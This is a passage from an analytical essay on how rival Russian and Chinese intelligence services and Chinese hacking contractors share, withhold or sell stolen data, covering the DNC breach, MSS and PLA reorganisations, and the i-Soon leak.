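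The two services' access overlapped. Guccifer 2.0's first post, for example, included a report on Donald Trump that the DNC had written in December 2015. APT29 was already in the network that month, so it could have read the report well before the GRU arrived in April, though whether it did is unknown. Shawn Henry, a CrowdStrike executive, told Congress that the company had indicators of theft but had not seen any data leave. The later publications show that the GRU took data, but they don't show whether APT29 did.

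### Discovery came before publication

The dates suggest that the GRU's publicity did not cause the SVR's removal from the network. The DNC's contractor spotted an intruder on 28 April, and CrowdStrike identified both groups in May. CrowdStrike had finished removing both groups by the time the first DNC documents appeared on 15 June. The DCLeaks site opened two days before the removal began, but investigators had known about both groups for weeks by then, and the site mainly carried emails from individuals' accounts.

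The FBI had noticed suspicious activity even earlier. An agent who called the contractor in September 2015 mentioned the "Dukes", a name researchers used for Russian government hackers. The FBI called again in each of the next three months. It therefore probably knew about APT29's intrusion long before APT29 lost its access.

A more plausible charge against the GRU is that its break-in alerted the contractor. APT29 had been in the network for most of a year when the GRU entered, and the contractor noticed trouble ten days later. He saw "very loud activity" on a server, where someone was opening several users' password vaults. CrowdStrike does not say which group was responsible, and both were stealing credentials. The timing suggests it was the GRU, but it could be a coincidence.

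An investigator called in to find one intruder was likely to find the other. In the use-or-hide model, two holders face this danger when they depend on the same source.

The GRU's malware was not fully removed in June. A Linux version stayed on the DNC's network until about October, the Grand Jury for the District of Columbia found. In September, two months after WikiLeaks posted the emails, the GRU also got into DNC computers hosted by another company, made backups of the data and moved them to its own accounts. It took about 300 gigabytes, according to CrowdStrike's timeline. There is no comparable public evidence on whether APT29 kept its access.

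Publication did hurt Russia, although outside the DNC's network. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence found that American officials at first took the break-in for ordinary espionage. Michael Daniel, the White House cybersecurity coordinator, was not surprised by it and thought the FBI should take it up with the campaigns. Even in mid-July, after a month of Guccifer 2.0's posts, most officials did not think Russia was trying to interfere in the election.

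After the election, President Obama imposed sanctions, expelled Russian government personnel and closed Russian diplomatic buildings. He was responding to the leak of the DNC emails, as well as Russia's probing of state voting systems and its social media campaign. Because SVR officers also work from embassies, the SVR probably shared the penalty for an operation in which it had no known part. If the SVR had been the only service in the network, the response might have been limited to changing passwords.

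### A handoff inside the GRU

Unit 26165 of the GRU did most of the hacking. It passed the stolen material to another GRU unit, 74455, which worked from a different building in Moscow and helped to publish it.

The two units' work was closely linked. The same pool of bitcoin paid for a private network account that Guccifer 2.0 later used and for the server that hosted DCLeaks. Unit 74455 managed the computers behind the false social media accounts that promoted the site. On the afternoon of 15 June, someone using one of its servers looked up English phrases such as "worldwide known" and "think twice about". A few hours later, those phrases appeared in Guccifer 2.0's first post.

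The wartime codebreakers rewrote reports so that the enemy would not suspect a source, but the DNC had already announced that Russians had broken in. The GRU left the documents largely recognisable, because they were only worth publishing if readers believed they were real, and lied about who had stolen them. DCLeaks was supposedly the work of American activists, and Guccifer 2.0 claimed to be a lone Romanian hacker.

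WikiLeaks further distanced the documents from Moscow and gave them a much larger audience. It asked Guccifer 2.0 for material in time for the Democratic convention and published the emails about three days before the convention opened, without disclosing who had supplied them.

The GRU may have published partly because it had been caught. On 31 May one of its officers was searching for what CrowdStrike had written about the GRU's malware, so the service had reason to think it would soon lose its access and had little left to protect. It created the Guccifer 2.0 persona in direct response to the DNC's announcement. But GRU officers had registered dcleaks.com on 19 April, the day after they entered the DNC's network and nine days before the alarm. They were planning to publish stolen material well before they had any known reason to fear discovery.

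The two services may have valued the emails differently. A service trying to influence an election gets the most use from stolen emails before the vote and very little afterwards, while a service trying to understand a possible future president can keep using the same access for years. The SVR could therefore have had good reasons to stay quiet even if nobody told it to, although its reasoning is not public.

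### Rivalry or design?

CrowdStrike blamed the duplication on poor relations between the Russian services. Dmitri Alperovitch, a co-founder, wrote that Western agencies would almost never enter the same target without first checking with one another, for fear of exposing each other's operations, but that in Russia such overlap was "not an uncommon scenario". He cited "Putin's Hydra: Inside Russia's Intelligence Services", a paper by Mark Galeotti, a specialist in Russian security, which the European Council on Foreign Relations published in May 2016. Galeotti wrote it before news of the DNC break-in, so he could not have fitted his argument to the case.

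The KGB and the GRU competed in Soviet times, and the number of competitors grew when the KGB was broken up under Boris Yeltsin. Its domestic part became the Federal Security Service (FSB), which has since expanded into foreign operations. Before 2014, the SVR treated Ukraine as a foreign country, the FSB treated it as home territory, and the GRU had its own people in Ukraine's security structures. When Ukraine's president fled to Russia in 2014, Putin punished the SVR for failing to foresee it. Although an FSB general had visited Kyiv ten days earlier, the FSB escaped blame and used the occasion to claim the lead in Ukraine.

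One of Galeotti's sources said that the SVR and the GRU collected virtually identical economic intelligence. Officers from both sometimes tried to win over their own embassies' economic staff to keep the latest figures from the other service. After the GRU's mistakes in the 2008 war with Georgia, the Kremlin took away its special forces and cut a thousand officers from its headquarters, and the other services tried to take over parts of its work. This gave the GRU good reason to want a success the president would notice.

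Galeotti describes the GRU as aggressive and the SVR as more traditional. But one of his sources heard the motto "better action than inaction" from SVR officers, so it may be too simple to call the GRU reckless and the SVR careful.

The other explanation, which the same European Council on Foreign Relations paper also supports, is that the leadership wants the services to overlap. Galeotti describes a "planned redundancy" meant to encourage risk-taking and give the Kremlin more than one source. Putin plays the services off against each other until their rivalry becomes inconvenient. He has refused to let the FSB absorb the SVR and become something like a new KGB. The journalist Yulia Latynina called the war between the services Russia's "separation of powers", with some whispering into the president's right ear and others into the left.

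No one can tell from the traces in the DNC's computers which of these explanations is right. Two services that never talk to each other would leave the same evidence as two services whose president had sent both to the same place without telling either about the other. To distinguish between the explanations, investigators would need evidence from Moscow about the orders each group received and what the Kremlin did with their reports.

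Still, the DNC looks like a poor choice for deliberate duplication. A second source can expose a lying or mistaken informant, but a second copy of an email from the same server adds no information, and the second break-in endangers the first. The Kremlin was also badly placed to compare the results. Galeotti found that each service briefed Putin separately, that direct comparison was very rare, and that neither of the offices handling their reports had a specialist assessment department.

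The most likely explanation is that Putin generally wanted Russia's intelligence services to compete, and nobody stopped two of them from choosing the same obvious target. Much of Galeotti's evidence comes from anonymous insiders, who may exaggerate their rivals' faults, but it is hard to explain why both groups stole the same passwords if they were coordinating.

The overlap has continued since then. CEPA's *War Without End* describes both the FSB and the GRU as responsible for repression at home and sabotage abroad. Galeotti (2024) reports in *Die Silowiki im Krieg* that the FSB has gained power and new responsibilities since the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022.

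### Sharing within the FSB

Russian hacking groups do sometimes share access to computers. In September 2025 the Slovak security company ESET reported that two groups linked to the FSB, Gamaredon and Turla, had worked together in Ukraine. Gamaredon breaks into many computers and makes little effort to hide, while Turla is more selective and uses more sophisticated tools. ESET saw Gamaredon's tools restart Turla's spying software on one machine and install it on others.

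Turla has a history of hijacking other hackers' systems, so a shared machine would not by itself prove consent. ESET considered hijacking but judged cooperation more likely.

Governments have linked the two groups to different centres of the FSB. If that is right, the sharing was between departments under one director, much as the GRU's handoff was. This should be easier than sharing between services, because a director gets the credit whichever department succeeds and can order one to help the other. The SVR and the GRU have no common superior below the president, and an SVR chief who gave the GRU a way into the DNC would have been helping a competitor for the president's favour.

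Separate services can cooperate when someone forces them to. Before the 2014 Winter Olympics in Sochi, Dmitry Kozak, the deputy prime minister in charge of the event, set up a joint task force under the FSB's head of counter-intelligence. The government made clear that the officials' careers depended on results and on sharing intelligence. Without that pressure, an FSB officer told Galeotti, "we would have continued to play our usual games". Services can also cooperate out of self-interest. In 2003 the FSB, the SVR and the GRU together broke up FAPSI, the government's communications and electronic intelligence agency, though within a few years the FSB wanted the GRU's share.

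The comparison between 2016 and 2025 is weaker than it looks, because the FSB groups were working during a war. Outsiders can also detect some kinds of sharing much more easily than others. A security company can find evidence on the victim's computer when one group's tools install another's, but CrowdStrike would have had no way of knowing if an SVR officer had handed the GRU a disk of DNC files.

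## China's Ministry of State Security and the People's Liberation Army

China, like Russia, has a civilian intelligence service and a military one that answer to different superiors. Hackers from both the Ministry of State Security (MSS) and the People's Liberation Army (PLA) steal from foreign governments and companies, and analysts often call the two rivals. Some evidence supports this, but less than for the Russian services. Much of the argument rests on organisation charts, which have changed several times since 2015.

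### Two chains of command

China's leaders created the MSS in 1983 by merging what was left of the Communist Party's Investigation Department with the intelligence and counter-intelligence branches of the Ministry of Public Security, the national police. MSS officers recruit informants abroad, break into foreign networks, catch spies in China and watch the party's opponents. Its first minister came from the police ministry, and according to Mattis, the MSS has competed with that ministry for work and influence ever since.

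The MSS formally belongs to the State Council, China's cabinet, but Costello (2016), in *Chinese Intelligence Agencies*, presumed that its real orders came from the party's Central Political-Legal Affairs Commission. The commission oversees the police and domestic security and reports to the Politburo Standing Committee, the small group at the top of the party.

The PLA answers to the Central Military Commission (CMC), which Xi Jinping chairs. In 2012 the CMC had only two civilian members, and Mattis thought that other civilian leaders had little direct influence over the PLA. A minister could ask for a report from a military informant but could not order it.

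In 2015, three departments of the General Staff did most of the PLA's intelligence work. A reform that began at the end of that year abolished the General Staff, and *China's Strategic Support Force* (Costello and McReynolds, 2019) traces where many of its units went.

| Department in 2015 | Main intelligence work | Where most of it went |
|---|---|---|
| Second | Informants, military attachés, satellite and drone images | Probably the Intelligence Bureau of the new Joint Staff Department, except for the satellites |
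| Third | Intercepted communications, hacking for espionage | Strategic Support Force |
| Fourth | Radar and other electronic signals, jamming, attacks on enemy networks | Strategic Support Force |

The Second Department collected foreign political intelligence as well as military secrets, so its work overlapped with that of the MSS.

### The army's hackers and the ministry's rise

The Third Department was the first Chinese service to use hacking for espionage on a large scale. Kozy (2022), who had worked for the FBI and CrowdStrike, dates its campaign to 2003 in *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*. That year, hackers began Titan Rain, a series of intrusions into American and British government systems. Kozy describes the army's methods as noisy "smash-and-grab". Its units stole from companies as well as governments and left plenty of evidence. In 2013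 the American security company Mandiant published a report on Unit 61398 in Shanghai. The next year CrowdStrike exposed a second unit, and American prosecutors charged five of Unit 61398's officers with stealing from companies.

The MSS had suffered defections, and several of its senior officials lost their posts in the anti-corruption campaign that Xi began in 2012. Kozy argues that this early purge helped the ministry, because by 2015 it had less corruption and moonlighting than the PLA. Chen Wenqing, who took over the ministry that year, came from the party watchdog that had made many of the arrests.

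The MSS also found it easier to hire hackers because they did not have to do physical training or live in military dormitories. It ran a centre that reviewed software for the government, which let it see which Chinese researchers were finding serious flaws. Microsoft gave this centre its source code in 2003 as part of a security agreement. Kozy thinks the centre and its public database of flaws later delayed some reports so that state hackers could use the flaws first. In one case, hackers working for the ministry's Hainan office exploited a flaw a month before it became public that a Chinese company had found it.

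Kozy believes that the army's economic espionage probably passed to the MSS at about the time the PLA reform began. No order transferring it is public. Costello reported in June 2016 that intrusions into American companies had fallen significantly over the previous year and a half. The decline would therefore have begun around the end of 2014, months before Xi and President Obama jointly renounced commercial hacking in September 2015, and about a year before the reform. The American charges of May 2014 came early enough to be a cause. But researchers count only the intrusions they detect, so part of the decline may have come from hackers learning to avoid detection.

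A few days before news of the DNC break-in, Costello said he expected central control to make Chinese hacking rarer, more selective and more careful, which he called the "Russian" model. By 2022 Kozy was describing almost the opposite, with hackers linked to the MSS becoming "increasingly brazen". The two accounts are partly compatible, because Costello was reasoning mainly about an army under tighter command, while much of the work had gone to the MSS, which relied on scattered local offices and private contractors.

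### The Strategic Support Force

The PLA set up the Strategic Support Force on 31 December 2015 to bring its space, electronic and cyber units together. Until then the Third Department had spied on foreign networks, the Fourth had planned attacks on them, and another department had defended the PLA's own. Costello and McReynolds call this reorganization "bricks, not clay", because the PLA moved whole units under new commanders without rebuilding them. Many units kept their old addresses and telephone numbers, so Costello and McReynolds could trace them through contracts and other public documents. The Force reported directly to the Central Military Commission, while most other units took their operational orders from regional commands.

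The merger also changed who decided whether the army should use its access to a foreign network or keep it hidden. A Third Department hacker who had broken into a foreign electricity company would want to keep reading its files unnoticed. A planner from the Fourth might prefer to save the same access for wartime sabotage, or to use it at once. After 2015 both had the same commander, who could choose between these options, and Kozy thought the Force was probably already making such choices.

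Kozy also described a scenario for a wartime handoff from the MSS. The ministry would give the Force's attack units control of its contractors' access to foreign networks and advise them on which targets were worth attacking. He gave no example of this happening.

China disbanded the Strategic Support Force in April 2024. Its hackers went to a new Cyberspace Force, and a new Information Support Force took charge of the PLA's own networks. *Redesigning state security* (Joske and Jeon, 2025) cites the analyst J. Michael Dahm, who saw the change as a response to corruption, bureaucratic infighting and poor performance. If Dahm is right, eight years under one command had not ended the infighting within the PLA.

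### Purges in the army and a stable ministry

The PLA was in upheaval throughout 2026. The Straits Times' *Xi replaces anti-corruption leader in purge of China's army* (2026) describes the campaign Xi began in mid-2023 as the country's biggest military purge in half a century. In June 2026 six senior officers lost their seats in the national legislature. *China removes 6 generals from legislature amid ongoing anti-corruption drive* (Zhang, 2026) names one of them as General Xu Xueqiang of the Central Military Commission's Equipment Development Department, which manages weapons programmes and would have an obvious use for stolen designs.

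In August China removed Generals Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli from the state Central Military Commission, the counterpart of the party's commission. The state commission once had seven members and now has two active ones, including Xi, according to AsiaOne's *China removes 2 top generals from supreme military command body* (2026). Liu had run the Joint Staff Department, which contains the Intelligence Bureau.

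CNA's *What China’s new PLA leaders reveal about Xi’s unfinished military rebuild* (2026) reported that acting or unconfirmed officers appeared to hold many other senior posts that month. By November, outsiders were identifying new regional commanders by their insignia and their seats at a meeting in Beijing, according to The Star's *China’s new PLA theatre chiefs identified as anti-corruption drive clears ranks* (2026). An acting officer is in a weak position to demand a stolen asset from another service, though he may badly need a success.

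The MSS has been more stable. Chen Yixin was still its minister in September 2026, when China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) reported that he had called for a comprehensive system to control AI risks. Joske and Jeon think the ministry enjoys more of Xi's trust than before and has gained new work as a result. They found signs of a reorganisation in late 2018 or 2019 that probably created one bureau for political security and another for data and AI research.

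A 2023 list of award candidates from Hainan mentions a "Political Security Protection Division" in the provincial state security department. Provincial offices usually copy the ministry's structure, so Joske and Jeon infer that Beijing has a bureau of the same kind. Their evidence for the data bureau includes an unnamed national ministry's job advertisement for AI researchers in Beijing. Both inferences are reasonable, but the MSS has never published an organizational chart that could confirm them.

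At least six analysts have published contradictory accounts of the ministry's structure. The numbers assigned to bureaus also change. In 2022 Kozy placed the software-review centre in the 13th Bureau, which was correct before the reorganisation, but according to Joske and Jeon, that bureau was hunting foreign spies by 2021.

Analysts also disagree about the ministry's place in politics. Costello wrote in 2016 that all the party's factions wanted the intelligence services to stay neutral, because earlier leaders had used charges of espionage to purge their enemies. Mattis, in a 2019 book with Matthew Brazil, thought that the MSS played only a minor part in leadership struggles. Joske and Jeon argue that a political security bureau would give the ministry a major part in them. The police ministry already has a bureau with the same name, and they suggest that Xi created a rival because he distrusted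 leading police officials. This looks like the duplication rulers use to protect themselves from coups, but the rivals here are the MSS and the police, not the MSS and the army.

### Provincial bureaus and the centre

Provincial and city bureaus run most of China's foreign intelligence operations, both human and cyber. A theft attributed to the MSS may therefore be the work of an office in Shanghai or Nanjing. Schwarck (2024), in *The Power Vertical*, used local yearbooks, official notices and officers' essays to find out who controlled these offices.

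For the ministry's first 17 years, the local party mostly controlled its local bureaus. A city's party committee chose the bureau's leaders, decided how many staff it had and paid their salaries. The ministry could refuse to agree to an appointment, but a higher party committee made the final decision. The ministry also paid for operations, but this gave it little influence. One city bureau in Guangxi spent an average of 40.4 million yuan a year on administration between 1997 and 2004, and only 1.43 million on operations.

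Local leaders used this power to hold back bad news that might embarrass them and to block bureaus from placing undercover officers in other government departments. Some worried that more state security work would frighten away foreign and Taiwanese investors. A bureau chief in Jiangxi complained that the ministry was responsible for operations but could not promote or dismiss the people who carried them out, so bureaus in different regions struggled to work together.

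In 2000 the party put the MSS's city bureaus under the provincial bureaus. Hubei closed four of its city bureaus and kept nine, and the bureau in Baoji lost almost a fifth of its staff. In Xiamen, which faces Taiwan, the bureau moved people from support departments into investigations and foreign work. The provincial bureaus stayed under provincial leaders until 2016 or 2017, when the MSS gained control of their personnel, budgets and oversight.

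Schwarck admits that there is little direct evidence of the second reform. Provincial governments stopped listing state security among their departments, and officials began to describe the system as "vertically led". In September 2024 Chen told newly promoted provincial chiefs that the ministry's party committee had carefully selected them, and urged them to put its "vertical management" into practice. Joske and Jeon accept Schwarck's account as likely but not certain.

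Schwarck's account contradicts some earlier descriptions. Mattis in 2012 and Costello in 2016 both wrote that local bureaus reported to local party committees as well as to their ministry. Costello spoke just as the second reform was starting, so the reform may have made his description outdated. But if Schwarck is right about 2000, city leaders had lost control of city bureaus more than a decade before Mattis wrote.

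The old system gave bureaus reasons to keep what they stole. If the Shanghai bureau had obtained the design of a foreign chip in 1998, the committee that appointed its chief would have wanted the design to go to a Shanghai factory, even if a factory in Wuhan could have made better use of it. Since 2017 the ministry has been able to promote or dismiss the chief, so it can send such a design to Wuhan and expect the bureau to obey.

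State security bureaus may still compete under central control. Kozy links separate hacking groups to the state security offices in Shanghai, Sichuan, Hainan and Nanjing. The chiefs of these offices now depend on the same superiors for promotion, so two of them may race to report the same intelligence first. Schwarck's sources describe bureaus that failed to cooperate, which is not quite the same as competing for a target. He thinks the ministry can now direct joint operations more easily. Bureaus have also kept their seats on local security committees, so they probably still accept some requests from local leaders.

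### How much rivalry is documented?

Kozy gives the most direct evidence of competition between the MSS and the PLA. Security companies have often found several Chinese groups on one network at the same time, collecting the same information with different operators and tools. CrowdStrike found the two Russian services doing much the same at the Democratic National Committee. But the Chinese groups may not have belonged to different services, since two MSS bureaus or two PLA units could leave similar traces. Kozy thought coordination was probably improving by 2022, as the PLA gained better control of its hackers.

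In another case, the MSS offered better pay, a simpler hiring process and more freedom to win over a hacker whom army recruiters had already approached. This is clear evidence that the two services compete for staff, as private employers do, but not of whether either would withhold a stolen file from the other. There is no well-documented public case of such a refusal.

There are some signs of sharing between the MSS and the PLA. In January 2021 a group known as Hafnium began exploiting flaws in Exchange, Microsoft's email server software. Other Chinese groups soon used the same exploit, some probably before Microsoft released a fix. Kozy connects two of these groups to the MSS and two to former PLA units, although most of the links are only suspected. He takes this as a hint that China has a domestic network for sharing software flaws.

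However, the MSS and the PLA may not have dealt with each other directly. Microsoft warned selected security companies of flaws up to a week before it fixed them, and Kozy suspects that Chinese companies passed on the details. Groups on both sides also used versions of PlugX, a program for controlling other people's computers, which Kozy thinks came from a common supplier.

Once several groups had the Microsoft Exchange exploit, none had much reason to save it for later, especially since Microsoft's fix would soon make it much less useful.

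Other arguments for rivalry are inferences from how the agencies are organized. The MSS and the PLA report to separate superiors and share some targets, so it would be surprising if they never competed. But Mattis raised such competition only as a question. Costello called China's agencies a "collection of independent agencies", which means they are separate but not necessarily hostile. The Cipher Brief's *The Black Box of China's Chinese Intelligence Services*, which follows Mattis's essay closely, lists coordination between the civilian and military agencies among the things outsiders do not know.

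The MSS and the PLA probably duplicate some of each other's work, and they have competed for at least one recruit. It is plausible but unproven that they habitually withhold secrets from each other. The lack of known cases is only weak evidence against this, because outsiders would rarely hear of one.

### Who could settle a dispute

Suppose the state security bureau in Jiangsu steals the design of a ship's turbine, and a civilian engine maker and a naval research institute both want it. Since the reforms of 2016–17, the ministry in Beijing can overrule the bureau, but neither the ministry nor the navy can give the other orders.

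SASTIND, the state agency for defence science and industry, may be China's closest equivalent to the Soviet Military-Industrial Commission. Drawing on a book by Nicholas Eftimiades, Kozy says that one SASTIND department probably turns gaps in Chinese technology into collection requirements. It gives these to the MSS and most likely to military intelligence. Another department sends its own staff abroad with Chinese scientists to collect information. If SASTIND had asked for the turbine, it would know which institute needed it. But SASTIND is a government agency with no command over the PLA, and Kozy could not establish how the two services divided its requirements.

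Several party bodies rank higher:

- The Central Political-Legal Affairs Commission can instruct the MSS but not the navy.
- The CMC can instruct the navy but not the MSS.
- The National Security Commission, which the party announced in November 2013 and Xi heads, has the task of coordinating "major issues" of national security. Costello expected it to concentrate on domestic stability, and could not tell whether it had any part in intelligence operations.
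- The Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, which Xi has also headed, deals with internet policy and network security. It would have a better claim to discuss a stolen computer program than a turbine.
- The Central Science and Technology Commission, created in 2023, stands above the ministries. Its budget and plans are secret, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *NYT*, a Turkish summary of a New York Times investigation.

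Xi is the obvious person to decide a serious dispute, since he chairs the CMC and heads the party to which the MSS answers. The purge has probably increased his control, because few generals are left on the CMC to argue the army's case. But subordinates have to choose which disputes to bring him, and one over a turbine design might not seem worth his time. If nobody appeals to him, the MSS keeps the design and decides who gets a copy. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 would not help the navy much either, because its requirement that companies and government departments help the MSS collect intelligence does not settle who should receive the results.

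No public record shows Xi or any of these bodies ruling on a dispute over a stolen asset. It is often unclear even which agency held an asset first. In 2015 the United States discovered that hackers had stolen the records of 21.5 million people from the Office of Personnel Management, which handled background checks on federal workers. A year later Costello could say only that the MSS had either stolen the records or ended up with them. Kozy later linked the theft to hackers working for the ministry in Nanjing.

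The same hackers' work is also one of the better-documented examples of how stolen information reaches a user. They broke into Western companies that supplied parts for the C919, a Chinese airliner, to help the state's own aircraft industry. Preparations began soon after Chinese firms signed joint ventures with Western suppliers. MSS officers who recruited informants worked closely with the hackers, and the two groups tried to cover each other's tracks. In this case the MSS could serve a civilian customer without the PLA.

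The ministry has taken a similar approach in its recent work on AI chips. Chen set up a working group that reports directly to him, helps Chinese companies obtain and smuggle advanced chips despite American export controls, and collects intelligence on the global chip industry. The Hitavada's *China’s spy agency made advanced AI chips priority* (2026), another summary of the New York Times investigation, says the campaign has lasted at least two years. Chen has repeatedly called the fight against Western technology restrictions an important responsibility of his ministry, according to Deccan Chronicle's *China's Spy Agency Made Advanced AI Chips Priority* (2026).

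Less is known about what the PLA receives. The newspaper also examined companies connected with a businesswoman whom American officials accuse of spying for the MSS. China calls the spying allegations "pure fabrication". About $3.6 billion in Chinese government money had passed through the companies, some of it for data centres that received Nvidia chips. The companies had mostly indirect links to defence contractors that supply the PLA, but The Hitavada notes that the research did not establish whether the army had used any of the computing power. The chip campaign is good evidence that the MSS can get scarce AI technology to companies, but there is no comparable public evidence of a regular route from the MSS to the PLA.

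## Chinese contractors and technology companies that handle stolen data

The MSS often hires private companies to hack for it, so the first holder of stolen material may be a business looking for a buyer. The best evidence comes from i-Soon, a company of about a hundred employees that Wu Haibo and Chen Cheng founded in Shanghai in 2010. On 16 February 2024 an anonymous user posted more than 570 of its files on the code-sharing site GitHub, including contracts, price lists and employees' chats. In March 2025 American prosecutors unsealed charges against Wu, Chen, six other employees and two officers of the Ministry of Public Security, China's national police.

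The files appear to be genuine. I-Soon employees told the Associated Press that the company and the police were investigating how the files leaked. According to HarfangLab's *A comprehensive analysis of I-Soon's commercial offering*, security researchers have also tied internet addresses in the files to known hacking campaigns. Some of the sales documents may be exaggerated. A Chinese government spokesperson said the government had "no links" to the reported activities.

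### Customers and prices

i-Soon's contract books sort its customers into four groups: public security, state security, the military and other companies, according to BfV's *The i-Soon-Leaks* (2024), a study by Germany's domestic intelligence service. Most were provincial or local police departments, Space War reported. The Department of Justice's *Sealed Indictment* counts at least 43 MSS and police bureaus among them.

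The leaked contracts name a military buyer, which the indictment does not. *Same Same, but Different* (Bernsen, 2024) found that the PLA's Hubei branch and the police in the city of Haikou both required i-Soon to deliver the contents of victims' mailboxes regularly.

i-Soon charged the MSS and the police the equivalent of $10,000 to $75,000 for each email inbox it broke into, and more if they wanted the contents analysed. Data from Vietnam's economy ministry brought in $55,000, according to Security Affairs' *Hacking firm I-Soon data leak revealed Chinese gov hacking capabilities*. Customers who preferred to do their own hacking could buy tools for 30,000 to 800,000 yuan. Wu put the company's revenue for 2021 at 70 million yuan, or about $9.7 million, while the prosecutors wrote of tens of millions of dollars.

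The police wanted more than information about crime. Recorded Future's *Attributing i-SOON* (2024) describes police customers whose targets included foreign governments and telephone companies, targets that analysts might have expected to interest the MSS. In April 2022 Chen sold or tried to sell the police an inbox from India's foreign ministry, advertised as containing information about an American military capability. The PLA would seem a more natural customer for that information, but the police are a possible holder too.

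### Stealing first and finding a buyer later

The MSS and the police often gave i-Soon its targets, but the company sometimes hacked targets on its own initiative and then looked for a customer. In July 2022 its employees got into at least one email account at the New York State Assembly and offered the emails to several MSS branch offices. To attract interest, they showed MSS officers a message to the Assembly from members of a religious organisation that China bans.

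The indictment describes several deals and attempted deals:

| Stolen material | Who obtained it | Customer |
|---|---|---|
| Emails of a Hong Kong newspaper executive, 2017 | i-Soon, on police orders | Police, then the MSS |
| Taiwanese foreign ministry inboxes, 2018 | An associate of i-Soon | MSS |
| Indian foreign ministry inbox, 2022 | An associate of i-Soon | Police (sold or offered) |
| New York State Assembly emails, 2022 | i-Soon | Several MSS offices (offered) |
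| South Korean foreign ministry inboxes, 2022 | An associate of i-Soon | MSS (offered) |

In the Hong Kong case, i-Soon gave the executive's emails to a police officer in February and gave the MSS data from the same account in May. The indictment does not record whether the police agreed to the second transfer. Under originator control, the police would have decided whether the MSS could have a copy. But i-Soon also had the data and could supply it directly to the MSS, its other customer.

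A secret is awkward to sell because buyers want to inspect it before they pay, and may not need to pay once they have read it. i-Soon dealt with this by extracting a few documents as samples. Access to an inbox is easier to sell than a single report because the buyer also pays for future emails, but that access can disappear before the sale. Chen was still offering the South Korean inboxes in late 2022, but the associate who had broken into them never regained access.

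HarfangLab noted hints in some of the leaked conversations that i-Soon kept dormant access to networks in the hope of finding a customer later. If so, the company was deciding for itself whether to use or hide that access, based on what it might sell. In September 2017 it also sold the police data from an earlier break-in, a spreadsheet of addresses in China from which people had visited a New York newspaper's website.

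Freelance hackers could add more steps between the theft of data and its delivery to the Chinese state. The FBI's *Beijing Leveraging Freelance Hackers and Information Security Companies to Compromise Computer Networks* (2025) describes how Yin KeCheng stole sensitive data and gave it to fellow hacker Zhou Shuai, who sold it with the help of an i-Soon employee. In 2013, Yin told an associate that he hoped to earn enough from American data to buy a car. Only some of the customers for such data had connections to China's government and military, according to a Justice Department statement in Flashpoint's *Justice Department Charges 12 Chinese Contract Hackers and Law Enforcement Officers*.

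Most of this trade was in emails, telephone records and personal details. i-Soon relied mainly on phishing emails and had little ability to find new software flaws, so it was not the company most likely to steal a closely guarded weapon design. A contractor that did get one would have few possible buyers and good reason not to offend the MSS, so it might hand the design over without bargaining.

### What a shared supplier does to compartments

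In August 2025 the American NSA and agencies in twelve other countries published a warning about Chinese hackers, including the group that security companies call Salt Typhoon. NSA's *Countering Chinese State-Sponsored Actors Compromise of Networks Worldwide* (2025) links the hacking to at least three companies:

- Sichuan Juxinhe Network Technology
- Beijing Huanyu Tianqiong Information Technology
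- Sichuan Zhixin Ruijie Network Technology

The hackers had been active since at least 2021. They changed the settings of telephone and internet companies' routers to keep long-term access, and broke into hotel and transport networks. Combined data from these networks could let Chinese intelligence follow a person's calls and movements around the world.

The agencies say the three companies provide products and services to "multiple units" of the PLA and the MSS. That describes the companies together, so one might work only for the MSS and another only for the PLA. Their warning also leaves out which service received the telephone records. The evidence that a single company served both is firmer for i-Soon, whose contract books include state security and military customers.

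A contractor might keep a hidden route into a foreign telephone network for an MSS bureau while also selling to a PLA unit. The bureau can tell only five of its own officers about the route, but the contractor's engineers also know about it, and its sales staff may too. They could offer the PLA unit the same telephone records. If the PLA unit then demanded a large download and the telephone company noticed, the MSS bureau would lose its access as well.

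Here two holders share one source, so each is less willing to wait before using it. A contractor is even less willing to wait if its customers pay on delivery, because it earns nothing from a route that nobody is using.

i-Soon did take some precautions. It kept a list of employees who handled confidential material, with a column for family or contacts overseas. The column was blank for everyone on the list, which may mean that such contacts disqualified people. But the list covered eleven parts of the company, including sales, finance and human resources, the BfV found. Employees also named victims in chat messages. When the files leaked, they exposed work for the police, the MSS and the PLA all at once.

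Contractors help to hide which agency ordered a theft. Lawfare pointed out that the police and the MSS use the same hacking companies, so outsiders may attribute one ministry's operation to the other. The FBI made a similar point about deniability. A Chinese service that hires a contractor can therefore hide from the victim more easily, but it has more trouble keeping secrets from other Chinese agencies.

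### Companies that process stolen data

i-Soon's products suggest that its customers had more trouble reading stolen data than getting it. One system sorted stolen emails with machine learning, picked out words such as "password" and mapped who wrote to whom. HarfangLab concluded that Chinese hackers were collecting more than their analysts could handle.

Larger companies may have done the same work on a much bigger scale. American officials told the journalist Zach Dorfman that China's services ordered private technology companies to "condition" stolen data, or process it into a usable form, and send it back. They said this included the American personnel records stolen from the Office of Personnel Management (OPM). Dorfman wrote the article, *Tech giants are giving China a vital edge in espionage*, for Foreign Policy in December 2020, and the Business Standard reprinted it.

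For example, a service might look for an undercover CIA officer by comparing those records with current travel data. This takes computing power and specialists that a spy agency may not have or want to pay for. One American official complained that the NSA and the CIA could not hand petabytes of intercepted data to Google or Amazon and ask for results the next week. American analysts had to process their own copy of the OPM data, which the official said "took us forever".

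Dorfman's series drew on interviews with more than three dozen current and former American officials, according to *China Beats the CIA Pt. III* (2021), a partial repost. Most of those who described the data processing were anonymous. William Evanina, then the top American counter-intelligence official, said on the record that Chinese technology companies "play a key role" in it. But the article does not cite a contract or order, or describe a specific job that a named company did. One official mentioned Alibaba and Baidu as companies China could call on, and neither company answered Dorfman's questions.

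Tencent responded to a different allegation, a former CIA official's claim that the MSS had invested in the company when it was starting out. It called the claim "entirely false" and said it complied with Chinese law like any other company there.

The officials had a reason to stress these ties, because the Trump administration was trying to restrict several Chinese technology companies. But some of what they said was less convenient for that campaign. A former counter-intelligence executive described the companies as hostages and said that their employees were angry about the extra work, which suggests that the companies were not simply an arm of the intelligence services.

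The i-Soon files support part of this account. In leaked chats, two senior employees discussed buying data from Qihoo 360, China's largest antivirus company and an investor in i-Soon. i-Soon could use the data to match accounts on QQ, a messaging service, with people's devices and real names, though this did not always work. If the employees were right, a large company was supplying customer data to a company that hacked for the state. That would be a close relationship, but it would not show that Qihoo 360 processed stolen files. Chinese services have probably used large companies' computers and engineers to process stolen data, although no public document ties a named company to a particular stolen dataset.

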